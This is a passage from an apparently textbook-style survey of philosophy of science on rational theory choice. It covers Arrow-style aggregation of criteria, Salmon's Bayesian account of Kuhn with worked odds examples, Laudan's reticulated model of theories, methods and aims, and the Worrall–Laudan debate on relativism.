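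Grades may be easier to give than numerical scores. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a solution of this kind, and Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, develops another. He imagines an astronomer around 1600 who gives these grades:

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency with physics | Good | Bad |
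| Simplicity | Fair | Very good |

Boyer-Kassem's rule compares the middle grades of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories, which are both "good", and breaks the tie in favour of the theory whose other grades are closer together. Ptolemy's theory therefore wins, unless simplicity counts twice, in which case Copernicus's does. He shows that infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy conditions similar to Arrow's, so he needs a further condition, which limits the effect of mistaken grades, to single out his own.

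The grades solve Arrow's problem because they come from a common scale, on which "good" for simplicity equals "good" for consistency. Astronomers who disagreed about the importance of physics might well reject that equivalence. A follower of Copernicus could also ask why even grades should break a tie. The rule shows what follows from a set of standards, but people with different standards can apply it correctly and still reach different answers.

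### Morreau: combinations that never occur

Michael Morreau attacked the condition of unrestricted domain. A voter who prefers one candidate could have preferred another, so a voting rule has to handle any combination of preferences. But if one theory has fewer adjustable parameters than another, no experiment could have changed that. A rule for choosing theories therefore need not handle cases in which the same two theories are ranked the other way round for simplicity.

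Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, shows how much difference this makes in a small model he calls Toy Science. Each theory in the model allows some possible states of the world and excludes others. A theory's simplicity depends only on the states it allows, and its accuracy depends on how close those states are to the ones that fit the data. Seven theories can be ordered in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so two criteria could produce more than 2.2 billion combinations of orderings if nothing restricted them. But the model has only 511 possible sets of data, and the simplicity ordering never changes, so at most 511 combinations can occur.

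Okasha accepted this criticism but denied that it removes the threat, because Arrow's result sometimes holds for much smaller sets of combinations. He reported a partial answer by the economist John Weymark for two criteria that never produce ties, one of which ranks the theories in a fixed order. Some rule then meets the remaining conditions, but any three theories include a pair whose order depends on one criterion alone.

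Avoiding Arrow's theorem is only a small part of choosing well, because a rule can easily meet the conditions without being sensible. Suppose theory A is always simpler than B, and B is always simpler than C. A rule could put A first whatever the data, and order B and C by accuracy. Neither criterion is a dictator, because accuracy does not affect A's place and simplicity does not decide between B and C. The rule also meets the Pareto and independence conditions. Yet it would keep A first however badly A fitted the data.

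Morreau also proves that a related theorem can limit theory choice if scientists use the same rule for many different sets of theories. Boyer-Kassem wants such a rule, and so keeps the unrestricted domain even if simplicity is fixed in each case. Morreau's objection is stronger for someone making one particular choice, such as an astronomer in 1600, than for someone who wants a general method.

### Marcoci and Nguyen: ambiguity and degrees of rationality

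Okasha set aside Kuhn's point that the criteria are ambiguous because he thought anyone could remove an ambiguity by splitting a criterion in two, for example by separating the simplicity of a theory's mathematics from the ease of calculating with it. Only the problem of how to weight the criteria would then remain. Alexandru Marcoci and James Nguyen replied in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* (2017) that Kuhn gave individual scientists a part in deciding what the criteria mean. They argued, with support from simulations, that taking this seriously removes the threat to rationality.

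Ambiguity about how to measure simplicity could remove the circle of three theories. Suppose one scientist's measure orders the theories A, C, B. Majority rule then gives the overall order A, C, B. Another scientist's measure might order them C, B, A, which gives the overall order C, A, B. Each scientist has a definite ranking, but they disagree about which theory is best, much as Kuhn expected. Each also needs a reason for their measure, since a scientist who picked one just to get a definite answer would have no reason to trust it.

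Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific rationality by degrees*, also object that Okasha treats rationality as all or nothing. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, likewise argues that a more nuanced view of what rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. Arrow's theorem implies that any rule will fail somewhere, but not how often. With three theories, three criteria and no ties, there are 216 possible combinations of orderings, and majority rule produces a cycle in only 12 of them. A method that works in the other 204 is still useful, though a scientist who faces one of the 12 needs another way to decide.

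### Salmon's Bayesian version of Kuhn

The models so far combine verdicts on theories, but Salmon's also describes how new evidence should change them. He uses Bayes's theorem, which relates a theory's probability after new evidence to its probability before. Kuhn supposed, for the sake of argument, that each scientist calculates probabilities by some Bayesian procedure, and asked whether all rational scientists must use the same one. Salmon suggests that they could all use the same procedure and still disagree, because they start with different probabilities.

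For a new theory N, an old theory O, a result E and background knowledge B, the procedure is:

P(N | E, B) / P(O | E, B) = (P(N | B) / P(O | B)) × (P(E | N, B) / P(E | O, B))

The left side gives the posterior odds, which are how many times more probable the new theory is than the old one once the result is known. The first ratio on the right gives the prior odds, which make the same comparison before the result is known. The last ratio compares the likelihoods, which are how probable each theory makes the result. Salmon compares two theories because the probability of a single theory also depends on how probable the result would be if some theory nobody has yet thought of were true. Nobody can estimate that probability, but it cancels out in the comparison.

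Kuhn's criteria enter mostly through the prior odds. A theory loses plausibility if it contradicts accepted physics, for example, and may gain some if it is simple. Fruitfulness affects both parts of the calculation, since unifying many facts may make a theory plausible, and the theory may also predict something that its rival makes improbable. Salmon treats scope differently, because a theory that covers more gives more information but is not therefore more likely to be true.

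A prior probability could reflect mere prejudice, so Salmon asks scientists to base it on how often similar hypotheses have succeeded. This offers a way to justify a preference for simplicity field by field, the local justification that Norton found missing in Kuhn. Simple laws have done well in physics, but a psychologist may have good reason to distrust a theory that explains every slip of the tongue in the same way. Scientists may disagree, however, about which hypotheses are similar. In 1700 a follower of Descartes might have grouped Newton's attraction with the discredited hidden powers of medieval philosophy, while a Newtonian grouped it with Kepler's successful mathematical laws. They could therefore assign different priors even if they agreed on the whole historical record.

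### Five results and two chemists

Different priors need not matter for long. Suppose a sceptical chemist puts the prior odds at 1:9 for the new theory, and an enthusiast puts them at 9:1. They then learn of five experimental results, and agree that each is three times as probable if the new theory is true as if the old one is. The results are independent, in the sense that, given either theory, one result does not make another more or less probable. Each result multiplies the odds by three:

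| Results so far | Sceptic's odds for the new theory | Enthusiast's odds for the new theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:9 | 9:1 |
| 1 | 1:3 | 27:1 |
| 2 | 1:1 | 81:1 |
| 3 | 3:1 | 243:1 |
| 4 | 9:1 | 729:1 |
| 5 | 27:1 | 2187:1 |

If these are the only two theories, the sceptic's probability for the new theory rises from 10 per cent to about 96, and the enthusiast's from 90 per cent to more than 99.9. The enthusiast's odds are still 81 times the sceptic's, but both chemists now strongly favour the new theory.

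This would fail if the sceptic had given the new theory a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by 243 is still zero. Salmon adopts the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony's advice to avoid such extremes for any theory that serious scientists propose. The results would also be weaker evidence if one faulty instrument had produced all five. And a theory can have favourable odds against its rival and still be false. In 1831 the Scottish physicist David Brewster admitted that the wave theory of light had unmatched success in prediction, but he did not believe it. He thought the invisible ether that was supposed to carry the waves was implausible, and he could not see how waves would explain the narrow dark lines in light that has passed through certain gases. The particle theory he preferred could not explain the lines either, and physicists eventually needed a theory that neither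 side had thought of.

Now suppose the sceptic denies that the five results bear on the choice, and so considers each result equally probable on both theories. Each one multiplies his odds by one, and he stays at 1:9. The enthusiast still reaches 2187:1, so the two chemists end up further apart after experiments that would otherwise have brought them together. Salmon acknowledges that convergence depends on agreement about likelihoods. He also assumes that the two sides share background knowledge, but leaves open whether they do when paradigms are incommensurable.

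### Which disagreements evidence can remove

Whether further evidence could persuade the sceptic depends on why he thinks the results are irrelevant. He may believe that the old theory, with an extra assumption, predicts them too. Phlogiston chemists took this position when they said that a metal absorbs something heavy as it loses phlogiston. Salmon points out that such an assumption makes the results less of a problem for the theory, but that scientists then have to ask how plausible the assumption is.

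Suppose the sceptic gives the extra assumption a 1% chance of being true if the old theory is true. With the assumption, the old theory makes the results as probable as the new theory does, and without it the likelihoods are as before. His prior odds on the new theory are 1:9, so the old theory's nine parts consist of 0.09 with the assumption and 8.91 without it. The five results leave the 0.09 unchanged and divide the 8.91 by 243, so the old theory keeps about 0.127 parts against the new theory's one. His odds on the new theory rise from 1:9 to about 8:1. To stay at 1:9, he would have to be certain of the assumption from the start. If he is only confident of it, chemists can test it separately, for example by looking for the heavy substance.

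Evidence can also change a standard that rests on a belief about the world. The Cartesian demand for a mechanism of gravity was a standard of this kind. A chemist who ignores weights because he distrusts balances, for example, may change his mind when several laboratories get the same figures.

But the sceptic may accept the results, and even agree that they make the new theory more probable, yet still prefer the old one because he wants chemistry to explain the qualities of substances. He is then not disputing any number in Salmon's formula. Scientists sometimes have good reasons to choose a less accurate theory. Salmon notes that general relativity corrects Newton's account of the slow turning of the earth's orbit by 3.8 seconds of arc per century, and that astronomers may still use Newton's theory because the calculations are much easier. They agree that general relativity is more accurate,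 but the difference is too small to matter for their purpose.

No number of further experiments on weights would give this sceptic a reason to change his preference. He would have one if somebody found a theory that also explained qualities well, like the invented theory with nine marks for each task. A long record of failure might also give him the kind of reason Siegel described for dropping the demand, but these models give no way to calculate how long he should wait.

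## Laudan's reticulated model of theories, methods and aims

A chemist who accepts every experimental result but still wants chemistry to explain the qualities of substances disagrees with his colleagues about an aim. Laudan's *Science and Values* (1984) is largely an attempt to show that argument can continue even then, though many philosophers have thought it must stop. Laudan held that scientists can criticise aims using theories and methods they already accept. If he is right, a community could replace its theories, methods and aims one after another and have reasons for each change.

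According to *An Alternative to the Traditional Model* (Lugg, 1986), Laudan wanted his book to offer one theory of rationality that explained both why scientists agree so much and why they disagree so often. He thought earlier philosophers had explained only one or the other.

### The hierarchical model

Laudan thought that most of his predecessors shared a picture of scientific argument that he called the hierarchical model. In this model, scientists who disagree about a theory appeal to shared methods. If they disagree about the methods, they appeal to shared aims and ask which method serves those aims better. The model has no higher level for settling disagreements about aims, so either scientists all have the same aims or they cannot resolve their differences by argument.

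Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a remedy works. They may agree to compare patients who take it with patients who do not. If one objects to that method but both want to save lives, they can still ask whether such comparisons help to find remedies that save lives. But if one wants to save lives and the other wants above all to follow an ancient authority, they have nothing further to discuss under the hierarchical model.

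Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, reports that Laudan had several well-known philosophers in mind. Hans Reichenbach, a logical empiricist, thought that scientists choose their aims by an act of will. Popper, on Laudan's reading, required only that a set of aims be consistent. Cíntora gives the example of a creationist who makes agreement with a literal reading of the Torah the central aim of science. That aim would justify methods that exclude modern geology and evolutionary theory. If nobody can criticise an aim, people can object to the creationist's methods only by pointing out that others want something else.

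The hierarchical model also leads quickly to Kuhn's conclusion. If aims are beyond argument and rival paradigms have different aims, no argument can settle a dispute between the paradigms. Laudan resisted this conclusion by denying that aims are beyond argument, though he accepted that they sometimes differ.

Laudan kept much of the hierarchy. He agreed that scientists often settle disputes about theories by appealing to methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to aims. But he thought this sometimes fails even when everyone agrees at the higher level. Lugg reports that Laudan denied that methods always "mandate a preference" between theories, or that only one set of methods can serve a given set of aims. Scientists can therefore share the same aims but disagree about methods, or share the same methods but disagree about theories, though Laudan considered such cases unusual.

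People can also agree about a theory while wanting different things from it. Two physicists in 1750 might both have accepted Newton's theory of gravitation, one because it predicted the tides and the other because he thought it revealed the true forces of nature. Laudan called it the "covariance fallacy" to assume that people who agree about theories share the same aims and that people who disagree about theories have different ones. The long quarrel between Priestley and Lavoisier, for example, is not in itself evidence that they had different aims.

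### Constraints in every direction

"Reticulated" means arranged like a net. In Laudan's reticulated model, theories, methods and aims constrain one another, and none of the three is more basic than the others:

- Theories and methods: scientists use methods to justify theories, but they also use theories to decide which methods work. An astronomer who understands how lenses form images knows which features of a telescope's image to trust.
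- Methods and aims: an aim justifies a method that is a good way of achieving it. In the other direction, scientists who can find no method for achieving an aim have a reason to doubt that anyone can achieve it.
- Theories and aims: these have to fit together. If scientists say they want one kind of theory but all their best theories are of another kind, they have to change either their aim or their opinion of the theories. A law of nature can also imply that an aim is impossible.

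Cíntora explains that Laudan understood a rule of method as a conditional recommendation of the form "if you want this result, do that." Experience can show whether doing that tends to produce the result, so scientists can discover that a rule is bad even if they never question their aim.

In Laudan's model, methods support theories and theories support methods. This circularity is harmless if the changes happen at different times, as in Kuhn's feedback loop between theories and values. But Kuhn relied on values changing little, whereas Laudan allowed aims to change completely, provided that something else stayed fixed and gave reasons for the change.

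### From one paradigm to another in three steps

Laudan attributed to Kuhn a holist picture in which a scientific community's theories (T), methods (M) and aims (A) all change together. On this picture, the community passes directly from (T1, M1, A1) to (T2, M2, A2). Because scientists are giving up M1 and A1, they can justify the move only by M2 and A2, which is the circularity Kuhn described.

Laudan replied that the community can reach the same endpoint through intermediate stages. Suppose the physicians of a town believe that bleeding cures a certain fever (T1). Their method is to prefer the treatment with the highest recovery rate (M1), and their aim is to find treatments that never fail (A1). Seven in ten patients recover after bleeding, and no other treatment has done better.

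Then someone tries a bark from abroad, and nine in ten patients recover. By their existing method, the physicians should now prefer the bark (T2). Their method and aim have not changed, so their own standards alone give those who defended bleeding a reason to abandon it.

Some years later the physicians notice that seven in ten patients also recover without treatment. Bleeding had evidently done nothing, yet the old method had led them to accept it. Since they want treatments that cure, they have a reason to adopt a better method and compare treated patients with similar untreated ones (M2). Their aim stays the same, and so does their belief in the bark, which passes the new test because nine in ten patients recover with it, against seven in ten without. If the bark had failed, they would have had to reconsider it, so a theory kept during a change of method may still have to be reconsidered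 afterwards.

Finally, after decades of such comparisons, the physicians have found no treatment that always works, and they come to believe that patients differ in ways that no examination can reveal. They stop looking for a treatment that never fails and look instead for treatments that improve a patient's chances (A2). They keep the bark and the method of comparison, having learned partly through that method that the old aim was hopeless.

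| Stage | Theory | Method | Aim | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Bleeding cures (T1) | Compare treatments with one another (M1) | Treatments that never fail (A1) | |
| After the first step | The bark cures (T2) | M1 | A1 | More patients recover, as M1 requires |
| After the second step | T2 | Compare treated with untreated patients (M2) | A1 | M1 accepts useless treatments, which do not serve A1 |
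| After the third step | T2 | M2 | Better chances of recovery (A2) | Results under M2, and beliefs about patients, show that A1 is out of reach |

A historian who has only the records from the first decade and the last would find two groups of physicians. The earlier group bleed their patients, never ask what happens without treatment, and hope for a treatment that never fails. The later group prescribe bark, insist on untreated patients for comparison, and talk of chances. They defend the bark by their method and the method by their aim, and they share no treatment, method or aim with their predecessors. The historian would naturally report a complete break and suspect a conversion. The records she lacks contain the arguments that connected the two groups. Physicians at neighbouring stages shared two of the three and could use them to argue about the third.

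The example shows only that such a path is possible, and historians have to find out whether scientists followed one. Chemists seem to have done so in part, since they were already using the balance when they accepted oxygen and stopped asking for common ingredients only later. Laudan discussed the dispute between Newton's followers and Descartes'. According to Lugg, he thought Descartes' physics had "largely run out of steam" by the 1740s, as its supporters increasingly recognised its difficulties. A historian who compared 1690 with 1750 would miss the decades in which Descartes' followers tried to fit their whirlpools to Kepler's laws.

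Galileo's work fits Laudan's model less easily because he presented a new theory of motion and the mathematical and idealised methods that supported it at the same time. For the model to fit, there must have been a stage at which people accepted some of his conclusions by older standards. His argument about two stones tied together could have persuaded an Aristotelian by those standards, but only of the negative conclusion that Aristotle was wrong about falling bodies.

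### Two grounds for criticising an aim

Laudan gave two grounds for rejecting a scientific aim. One is that the aim is "utopian", meaning that nobody can achieve it or that nobody could tell if they had. The other is that it conflicts with the aims implicit in the theories and practices its supporters accept.

Cíntora quotes Laudan's descriptions of three kinds of utopian aim:

- An aim is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out. Cíntora's example is certainty about universal laws in an immense universe, since nobody can examine every case.
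- An aim is semantically utopian if its supporters cannot say clearly what it is. Laudan thought that simplicity and elegance often have this weakness.
- An aim is epistemically utopian if its supporters can define it but have no criterion for telling when they have achieved it. Laudan put truth in this group, where truth means correspondence with the world.

These kinds of criticism differ considerably in strength. *Epistemic Values in Science* accepts the ban on demonstrably utopian aims but considers its scope very limited. Few scientists pursue something that contradicts a known law. It can also be hard to show that an aim is out of reach. Lugg asks whether the lack of any known method for achieving an aim is enough to show this. Often it isn't. In 1700 astronomers had no method that could measure the distance to a star, but Friedrich Bessel measured one in 1838. The physicians in the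 example might likewise have given up too soon, if a later test could reveal which patients the bark would not help.

Cíntora has a different objection. Laudan sometimes calls an aim utopian because no action would promote it, and sometimes because nobody can fully achieve it. But people can approach many aims that they cannot fully achieve. A judge can make a legal system fairer without believing that it will ever be perfectly just. Laudan might reply that the judge's real aim is more modest. Cíntora answers that people keep the ideal because they cannot say in advance how close to it would be close enough.

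Cíntora is right that it can be rational to pursue an unattainable ideal. In ordinary science, physicists who want exact measurements are not irrational, even though no instrument measures without error. But they could describe their aim as making the error as small as they can, which is achievable and does not require them to say how small is enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to describe an aim. Laudan's criticism still works against people who judge every theory by whether it reaches an unattainable ideal, such as a philosopher who rejects all of physics because none of it is certain.

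When an aim is criticized as vague, scientists usually have reason to clarify it, and sometimes they can. The Akaike criterion, for instance, replaces one vague idea of simplicity with a count of adjustable parameters.

The claim about truth is the most controversial, because many scientists say they want truth. Cíntora points out that Laudan doesn't explain whether a criterion has to be infallible. If it does, reliable prediction is also utopian, because a theory that has predicted every eclipse so far might fail at the next one. If fallible signs are enough, scientists can offer some for truth, such as agreement between independent lines of evidence. Laudan could answer that we can check past predictions directly but can't compare a theory with unobservable things. That makes success in prediction easier to recognise than truth, but it doesn't show that the search for truth is irrational.

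Laudan's other ground for criticizing an aim is that scientists who profess it may praise theories that don't meet it. Suppose a physicist insists that every good theory must provide a mechanism, but regards Newton's theory of gravitation as the best theory yet. This conflict gives him a reason to change something, but not necessarily his aim, since he could instead decide that he had thought too highly of Newton. *Epistemic Values in Science* raises a related worry, that this test may only justify changes of aim after the scientific community has already made them. The worry is reasonable when historians apply the test to past scientists, but a physicist who noticed the conflict in 1720 could have used it to decide what to do next.

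Neither ground for rejecting an aim determines what should replace it. The physicians who gave up looking for treatments that never fail could have turned to relieving pain instead of improving the chances of recovery. Cíntora also notes that some bad aims, such as collecting data at random or looking for false theories, are both achievable and consistent. Laudan excluded these by also requiring that new aims allow scientists to keep much of the exemplary work in their field. This requirement rules out the creationist's aim as well. It also gives existing science considerable authority over future aims, and Cíntora asks how much of the exemplary work scientists must keep and why that work deserves to be the model.

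### The method of hypotheses

Laudan's most detailed example of a change in standards comes from the study of light, heat and electricity. In the eighteenth century, many physicists explained these phenomena with "subtle fluids", thin and invisible substances such as the ether. Laudan (1981) argues in *The epistemology of light* that these theories set off a debate about method that probably reached further than the better-known debates about atoms and action at a distance. He returned to the episode in the third chapter of *Science and Values* to illustrate how scientists can come to reject an aim.

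The debate concerned the method of hypotheses, which tests claims about unobservable things by their consequences. Descartes and others who explained nature by tiny invisible particles had relied on it in the seventeenth century. Newton's followers distrusted it and thought scientists should infer general laws from observations and experiments, and avoid speculation about hidden causes. Laudan found few supporters of the method between 1700 and 1850, although it became orthodox in the twentieth century.

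Theories of subtle fluids conflicted with the official view that science should generalise from observed cases. Nobody could infer the existence of an invisible fluid that way, yet physicists who professed this standard admired theories such as Benjamin Franklin's account of electricity as a single fluid. Some of them then changed the standard they professed. George-Louis Le Sage, a physicist in Geneva, explained gravity by streams of minute particles that strike bodies from all sides. David Hartley, an English physician, explained sensation by vibrations in the nerves and the ether. Both argued that a hypothesis about unobservable things can earn acceptance by explaining the phenomena.

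The case of subtle fluids does not quite follow the sequence in the fever example. The physicians accepted the bark using their old method, but the official method of the eighteenth century did not allow subtle fluids at all. If people accepted the fluids only because they had already accepted the method of hypotheses, the case would support Kuhn. Le Sage and Hartley do seem to have defended a theory and a method together, using each to support the other.

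The wider community's change of mind fits Laudan's model better. Most physicists accepted the method much later, after the wave theory of light had made predictions that its opponents could check. Fresnel's bright spot counted in favour of the theory by a standard that both sides accepted. Supporters of the older method then had a reason to reconsider their ban on hidden causes, because a theory that broke it had succeeded by another of their standards. The philosopher William Whewell, who defended the wave theory, held that a hypothesis earns special support when it correctly predicts facts of a kind it was not designed to explain. This rule answered part of the old complaint about hypotheses, that anyone can invent one to fit known facts.

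Physicists gave up the ether in the early twentieth century but kept the method of hypotheses. By then they had other successful theories about unobservable things, especially atoms, so the case for the method no longer depended on the theories that had first supported it. This matters for Laudan's model because if a standard always had to be abandoned with the theory that introduced it, theories and standards would change as packages, which Laudan denies.

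### Blinded drug trials

In one medical example, the aim seems at first sight to stay the same throughout. *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, describes an imaginary team of researchers testing a series of sleeping pills. The team begins by giving the pill to people with insomnia and checking whether they sleep better. Then researchers learn that diet, exercise and stress can also affect the result, so the team adds a control group that receives no pill.

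Next they learn of the placebo effect, in which patients improve because they believe they are being treated. They switch to a blind trial, in which the control group gets sugar pills and the patients do not know which kind they have taken. Finally, they find that researchers who know which pills are real can give patients unintended hints, so the team makes the next trial double-blind.

At each stage the researchers want to know whether the pill works, and they change the test because they have a new belief about what can affect the result. Anyone who accepted both the aim and the discovery would have a strong reason to accept the new method, whatever they thought of any particular drug, so the change is not circular. A company whose pill did well in an uncontrolled trial might dislike the new rule, but it could not fairly complain that the rule assumes the pill is useless.

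However, a discovery can give scientists a reason to change their methods without making them do so. In 1784 a French royal commission, whose members included Franklin and Lavoisier, investigated the claim that a healer could cure people with an invisible magnetic fluid. The commissioners blindfolded some of the subjects and found that they reacted when they believed they were receiving the treatment, whether or not they were. So people knew about the effect of belief and how to control for it long before blind trials became routine in the mid-twentieth century.

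It is also doubtful that the aim stayed the same. *Placebo controls and epistemic control in orthodox medicine* describes a reversal in which medicine's method, once validated by the cures it produced, now validates the cures. A placebo-controlled trial measures how much a drug adds to the effect of being treated. A doctor who wants patients to get better by any honest means may also care about the effect of being treated, which includes the benefit of a trusted doctor's attention. According to the article, one consequence of the new method is a reduced view of what the relationship between doctor and patient can do. This resembles a Kuhn loss, because doctors can now answer one question very well but may have come to neglect another that their predecessors thought important.

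New findings continue to create difficulties for placebo-controlled trials. *The Elastic Ruler* points out that placebo responses vary between groups of patients and seem to be increasing over time. Suppose 60 of 100 patients improve on a drug and 30 of 100 on a placebo, so the drug appears to help 30. If 45 improve on the placebo in a later trial and 60 still improve on the drug, the same drug appears to help only 15. The article proposes treating a trial as something like a currency exchange rate, which gives the value of one changing thing in terms of another. Researchers who accepted this would keep using placebo trials but change what they infer from them, because of what they had learned by running them.

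### Barseghyan's law of method change

Hakob Barseghyan, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, later proposed a stricter connection between theories and methods. His law of method employment states that a community begins to use a method only when the method follows deductively from theories it accepts and other methods it already uses. The law is one of four in his general theory of scientific change. eCampusOntario's textbook says that specialists in this field, which they call scientonomy, accept the theory, but historians and philosophers of science more widely have not.

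Laudan said that theories constrain methods, which leaves scientists some choice, whereas Barseghyan's law requires deduction. The law also leaves out aims and describes only how methods change, not whether the new ones are better. Many historians doubt that any general theory of scientific change is possible, partly because scientific methods have varied so much. The law is a possible reply to that argument, because the way methods change could be constant even if no method is.

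The blind trial can test how far the deduction works. Suppose researchers already require trials to exclude every known alternative cause of improvement, and then accept that a patient's belief in the treatment can cause improvement. It follows that a trial must exclude the effect of belief, but patients must be unaware of what they are taking only if there is no other way to exclude it. Researchers might be able to separate it out by statistical analysis instead. The general requirement follows deductively from what they accepted, but blinding is one of several possible ways to meet it. Laudan's looser word "constrain" seems to describe that choice better.

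Failed blinding raises a different problem. In many trials that begin as double-blind, patients or researchers can tell who has the drug. In 2010 the CONSORT guidelines, which advise researchers on how to report medical trials, dropped their recommendation to report whether the blinding had worked, on the grounds that an effective drug may itself reveal who is taking it. One might have expected stricter rules. Barseghyan's law is not refuted by this, because it says when a community can adopt a method, not that it will adopt every method that follows from its beliefs. But the law alone would not have enabled anyone to predict what the community did.

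A method that scientists used before they accepted anything from which it follows would be a clear counterexample. The method of hypotheses might seem to be one, or at least to raise a puzzle about dates. The eCampusOntario textbook derives it from the beliefs that hidden mechanisms produce what we observe and that, once a fact is known, people can always invent several equally precise explanations of it. The textbook dates the first belief to the early eighteenth century, but Laudan found few defenders of the method for more than a century after that.

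The two accounts are compatible if scientists used the method while denying that they did. Barseghyan's theory defines a community's method as its implicit expectations, which may differ from what its members say in print. That definition agrees with Laudan's distinction between stated and implicit standards, but it makes the law harder to test. If historians infer the implicit method from the theories a community accepted, they cannot then treat the match between method and theories as a discovery. They need separate evidence of what people expected, such as prize committee reports or the objections opponents thought worth answering.

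Even a well-supported law of this kind would show only that a new standard follows from what a community already believed, and a bad standard can follow validly from false beliefs.

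## Whether piecemeal change needs a standard that stays fixed

In Laudan's model, scientists who revise one part of their outlook always hold another part fixed, but not necessarily the same part each time, so over several generations they could replace everything. John Worrall, a philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, argued in a 1988 review of *Science and Values* that this leads to relativism. Laudan replied in 1989, and the same journal printed Worrall's rejoinder directly afterward.

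### Worrall's charge and Laudan's reply

Worrall thought that calling a change in science an improvement requires a measure that applies both before and after it. *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (Sankey 1996) quotes Worrall's conclusion that without fixed principles we can speak of progress only "relative to the standards that we happen to accept now". Suppose physicists in one century judge theories by the mechanisms they supply, and those in a later century by their predictions. Each group can call its own physics better, and neither is right or wrong if no measure applies to both.

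Laudan answered that it makes no difference whether standards change. Even if people had reasoned by the same principles since science began, a relativist could still ask what justifies those principles. Astrologers have cast horoscopes by much the same rules for many centuries, but the age of the rules does not make them reliable. If we can show that some methods work better than others, we can defend today's methods even though scientists three centuries ago used different ones.

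Laudan is right that age does not justify a standard. But Worrall wanted a standard shared by both sides of a change, and people can share a standard that nobody has justified. Two merchants who use the same inaccurate scales will still agree about which sack is heavier. A complete answer to relativism would need a standard that is both shared and justified. Worrall concentrated on the first requirement and Laudan on the second.

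In his rejoinder, Worrall accepted that nobody can justify every principle. One can always ask for a further reason, so "the only way to avoid sceptical relativism is to dig in one's heels". He cited Lewis Carroll's parable in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles tells the tortoise that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. The tortoise adds this as a further premise, then asks why he must accept the conclusion now, and they never finish. At some point a reasoner has to follow a rule without first arguing for it.

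Worrall worried more about a different opponent, whose principles differ from those of present science and who points out that science may adopt them tomorrow. If any principle can change, Worrall saw no reason to give up those principles now that this opponent would have to accept.

### The kind of principle Worrall wanted fixed

Worrall spoke of an invariant core of principles for appraising theories, and of "basic principles of rationality". He did not want to freeze laboratory techniques. In *Publications*, an overview of his research, he writes that a new theory deserves to replace an old one if it has more predictive success, and that a fact can count as a predictive success even if it was known before the theory was proposed. He does not present this as the permanent core, but it shows how general such a principle could be, since chemists could apply it as easily as astronomers.

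A general principle of this kind can survive a change of method. As researchers moved step by step to double-blind drug trials, they kept to the rule that a trial should exclude other known causes of improvement. One could therefore say that their methods changed, or that they applied one method to new facts. The second description is informative only because the rule was definite enough for them to work out what changes each discovery required.

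Laudan claimed less about history than Worrall took him to claim. According to Sankey, Laudan held that some rather central principles had changed and that any principle could in principle change, not that all of them already had. Even this smaller claim is disputed. Abímbólá (2006), in *A Critique of Methodological Naturalism*, argues that one of Laudan's main examples, the change from the particle theory of light to the wave theory, does not show radical change in method. Fresnel's bright spot carried weight with supporters of both theories, which supports this argument. *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* objects that Laudan's short lists of examples are not serious history.

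The seventeenth century is a harder case for Worrall, because many Aristotelians ranked successful prediction below demonstration from causes. The principle of ranking theories by predictive success may therefore have been a permanent feature of physics since Newton, but not available to everyone who argued about Galileo.

### Rules as claims about what works

Laudan's answer to the relativist builds on his view that a rule of method has the form "if you want Y, do X". This view, which he called normative naturalism, treats such rules as empirical claims about which means achieve which ends. Popper told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions added only to save a theory from a failed prediction. In Laudan's version, scientists should avoid such hypotheses if they want theories with a high risk of being refuted.

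A rule of the form "to achieve Y, do X" is sound if doing X tends to produce Y better than the available alternatives do, and the evidence for this comes from the history of science. Sankey notes that some support can also come from analysing concepts. For example, an assumption designed to protect a theory from refutation obviously makes the theory less risky.

For example, doctors at an imaginary hospital who want remedies that also work elsewhere might run such a test by reviewing 100 remedies they once adopted. They had chosen 50 because patients praised them and 50 after controlled trials. Other hospitals later found that 15 of the first group and 40 of the second worked. This record supports the rule "if you want remedies that work elsewhere, require controlled trials", but only over relying on patients' praise, the one alternative the doctors compared with it.

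The other hospitals also needed a way to tell whether a remedy worked. If they used controlled trials, a doctor who trusts patients' praise could object that they had assumed the method in dispute. He would have less reason to object if they had counted deaths, because he can count those too. A track record is most persuasive when both sides can recognise success without using either rival method. Predictions often meet this condition. For example, both sides can check whether an eclipse arrives at the expected minute.

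Sankey thinks this view answers Worrall's original charge. If the evidence shows that a later method serves an aim better than an earlier one, the judgement that science has improved is more than a report of what we happen to accept. We can also tell Worrall's opponent that the chance of science one day adopting his principles is no evidence that they work. But this reply assumes that the opponent wants what the rest of us want from science.

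### What tests the testing rule

Testing a rule of method requires another rule for how to test it, and that rule needs testing in turn. Laudan proposed to stop this regress with a principle he called R1. According to R1, if one kind of action has consistently promoted an aim in the past and its rival has failed to, we should assume that the first is more likely to promote that aim in future.

He gave two reasons for accepting R1. Philosophers with otherwise opposed theories of method could all agree to it, so it can serve as common ground. He also thought that it is simply how anyone learns from experience, and that if R1 is not sound then "no general rule is". The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg recognised this as a version of an older defence of induction, which holds that if any method of prediction works, learning from past cases will.

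Sankey admits that R1 does not stop a determined sceptic, who can ask what justifies R1 too. He defends Laudan by arguing that the sceptic demands a kind of justification that nobody asks for in science or in ordinary life. That seems fair against someone who doubts everything equally. But Kuhn's problem was different, because the Cartesians and Newtonians who disagreed about gravity all believed that they could learn from experience.

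Sankey adds that R1 is open to revision, because it assumes that the past is a reliable guide to the future, and this might turn out to be false. But it is hard to see how anyone could revise R1 on the evidence. A scientist who reasoned that R1 would probably fail because it had failed before would be using the past as a guide to the future, as R1 recommends. Laudan himself described R1 as promising "a quasi-Archimedean standpoint", after Archimedes' boast that he could move the earth if he had somewhere to stand. He seems to have given Worrall one principle that every step in the model relies on and no step replaces.

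Worrall gains less from this concession than he hoped. R1 ranks methods for someone who already has an aim. A chemist could use it to decide which procedure gives the most stable weights, but not whether chemistry should explain weights or the qualities of metals.

### Goals that define science

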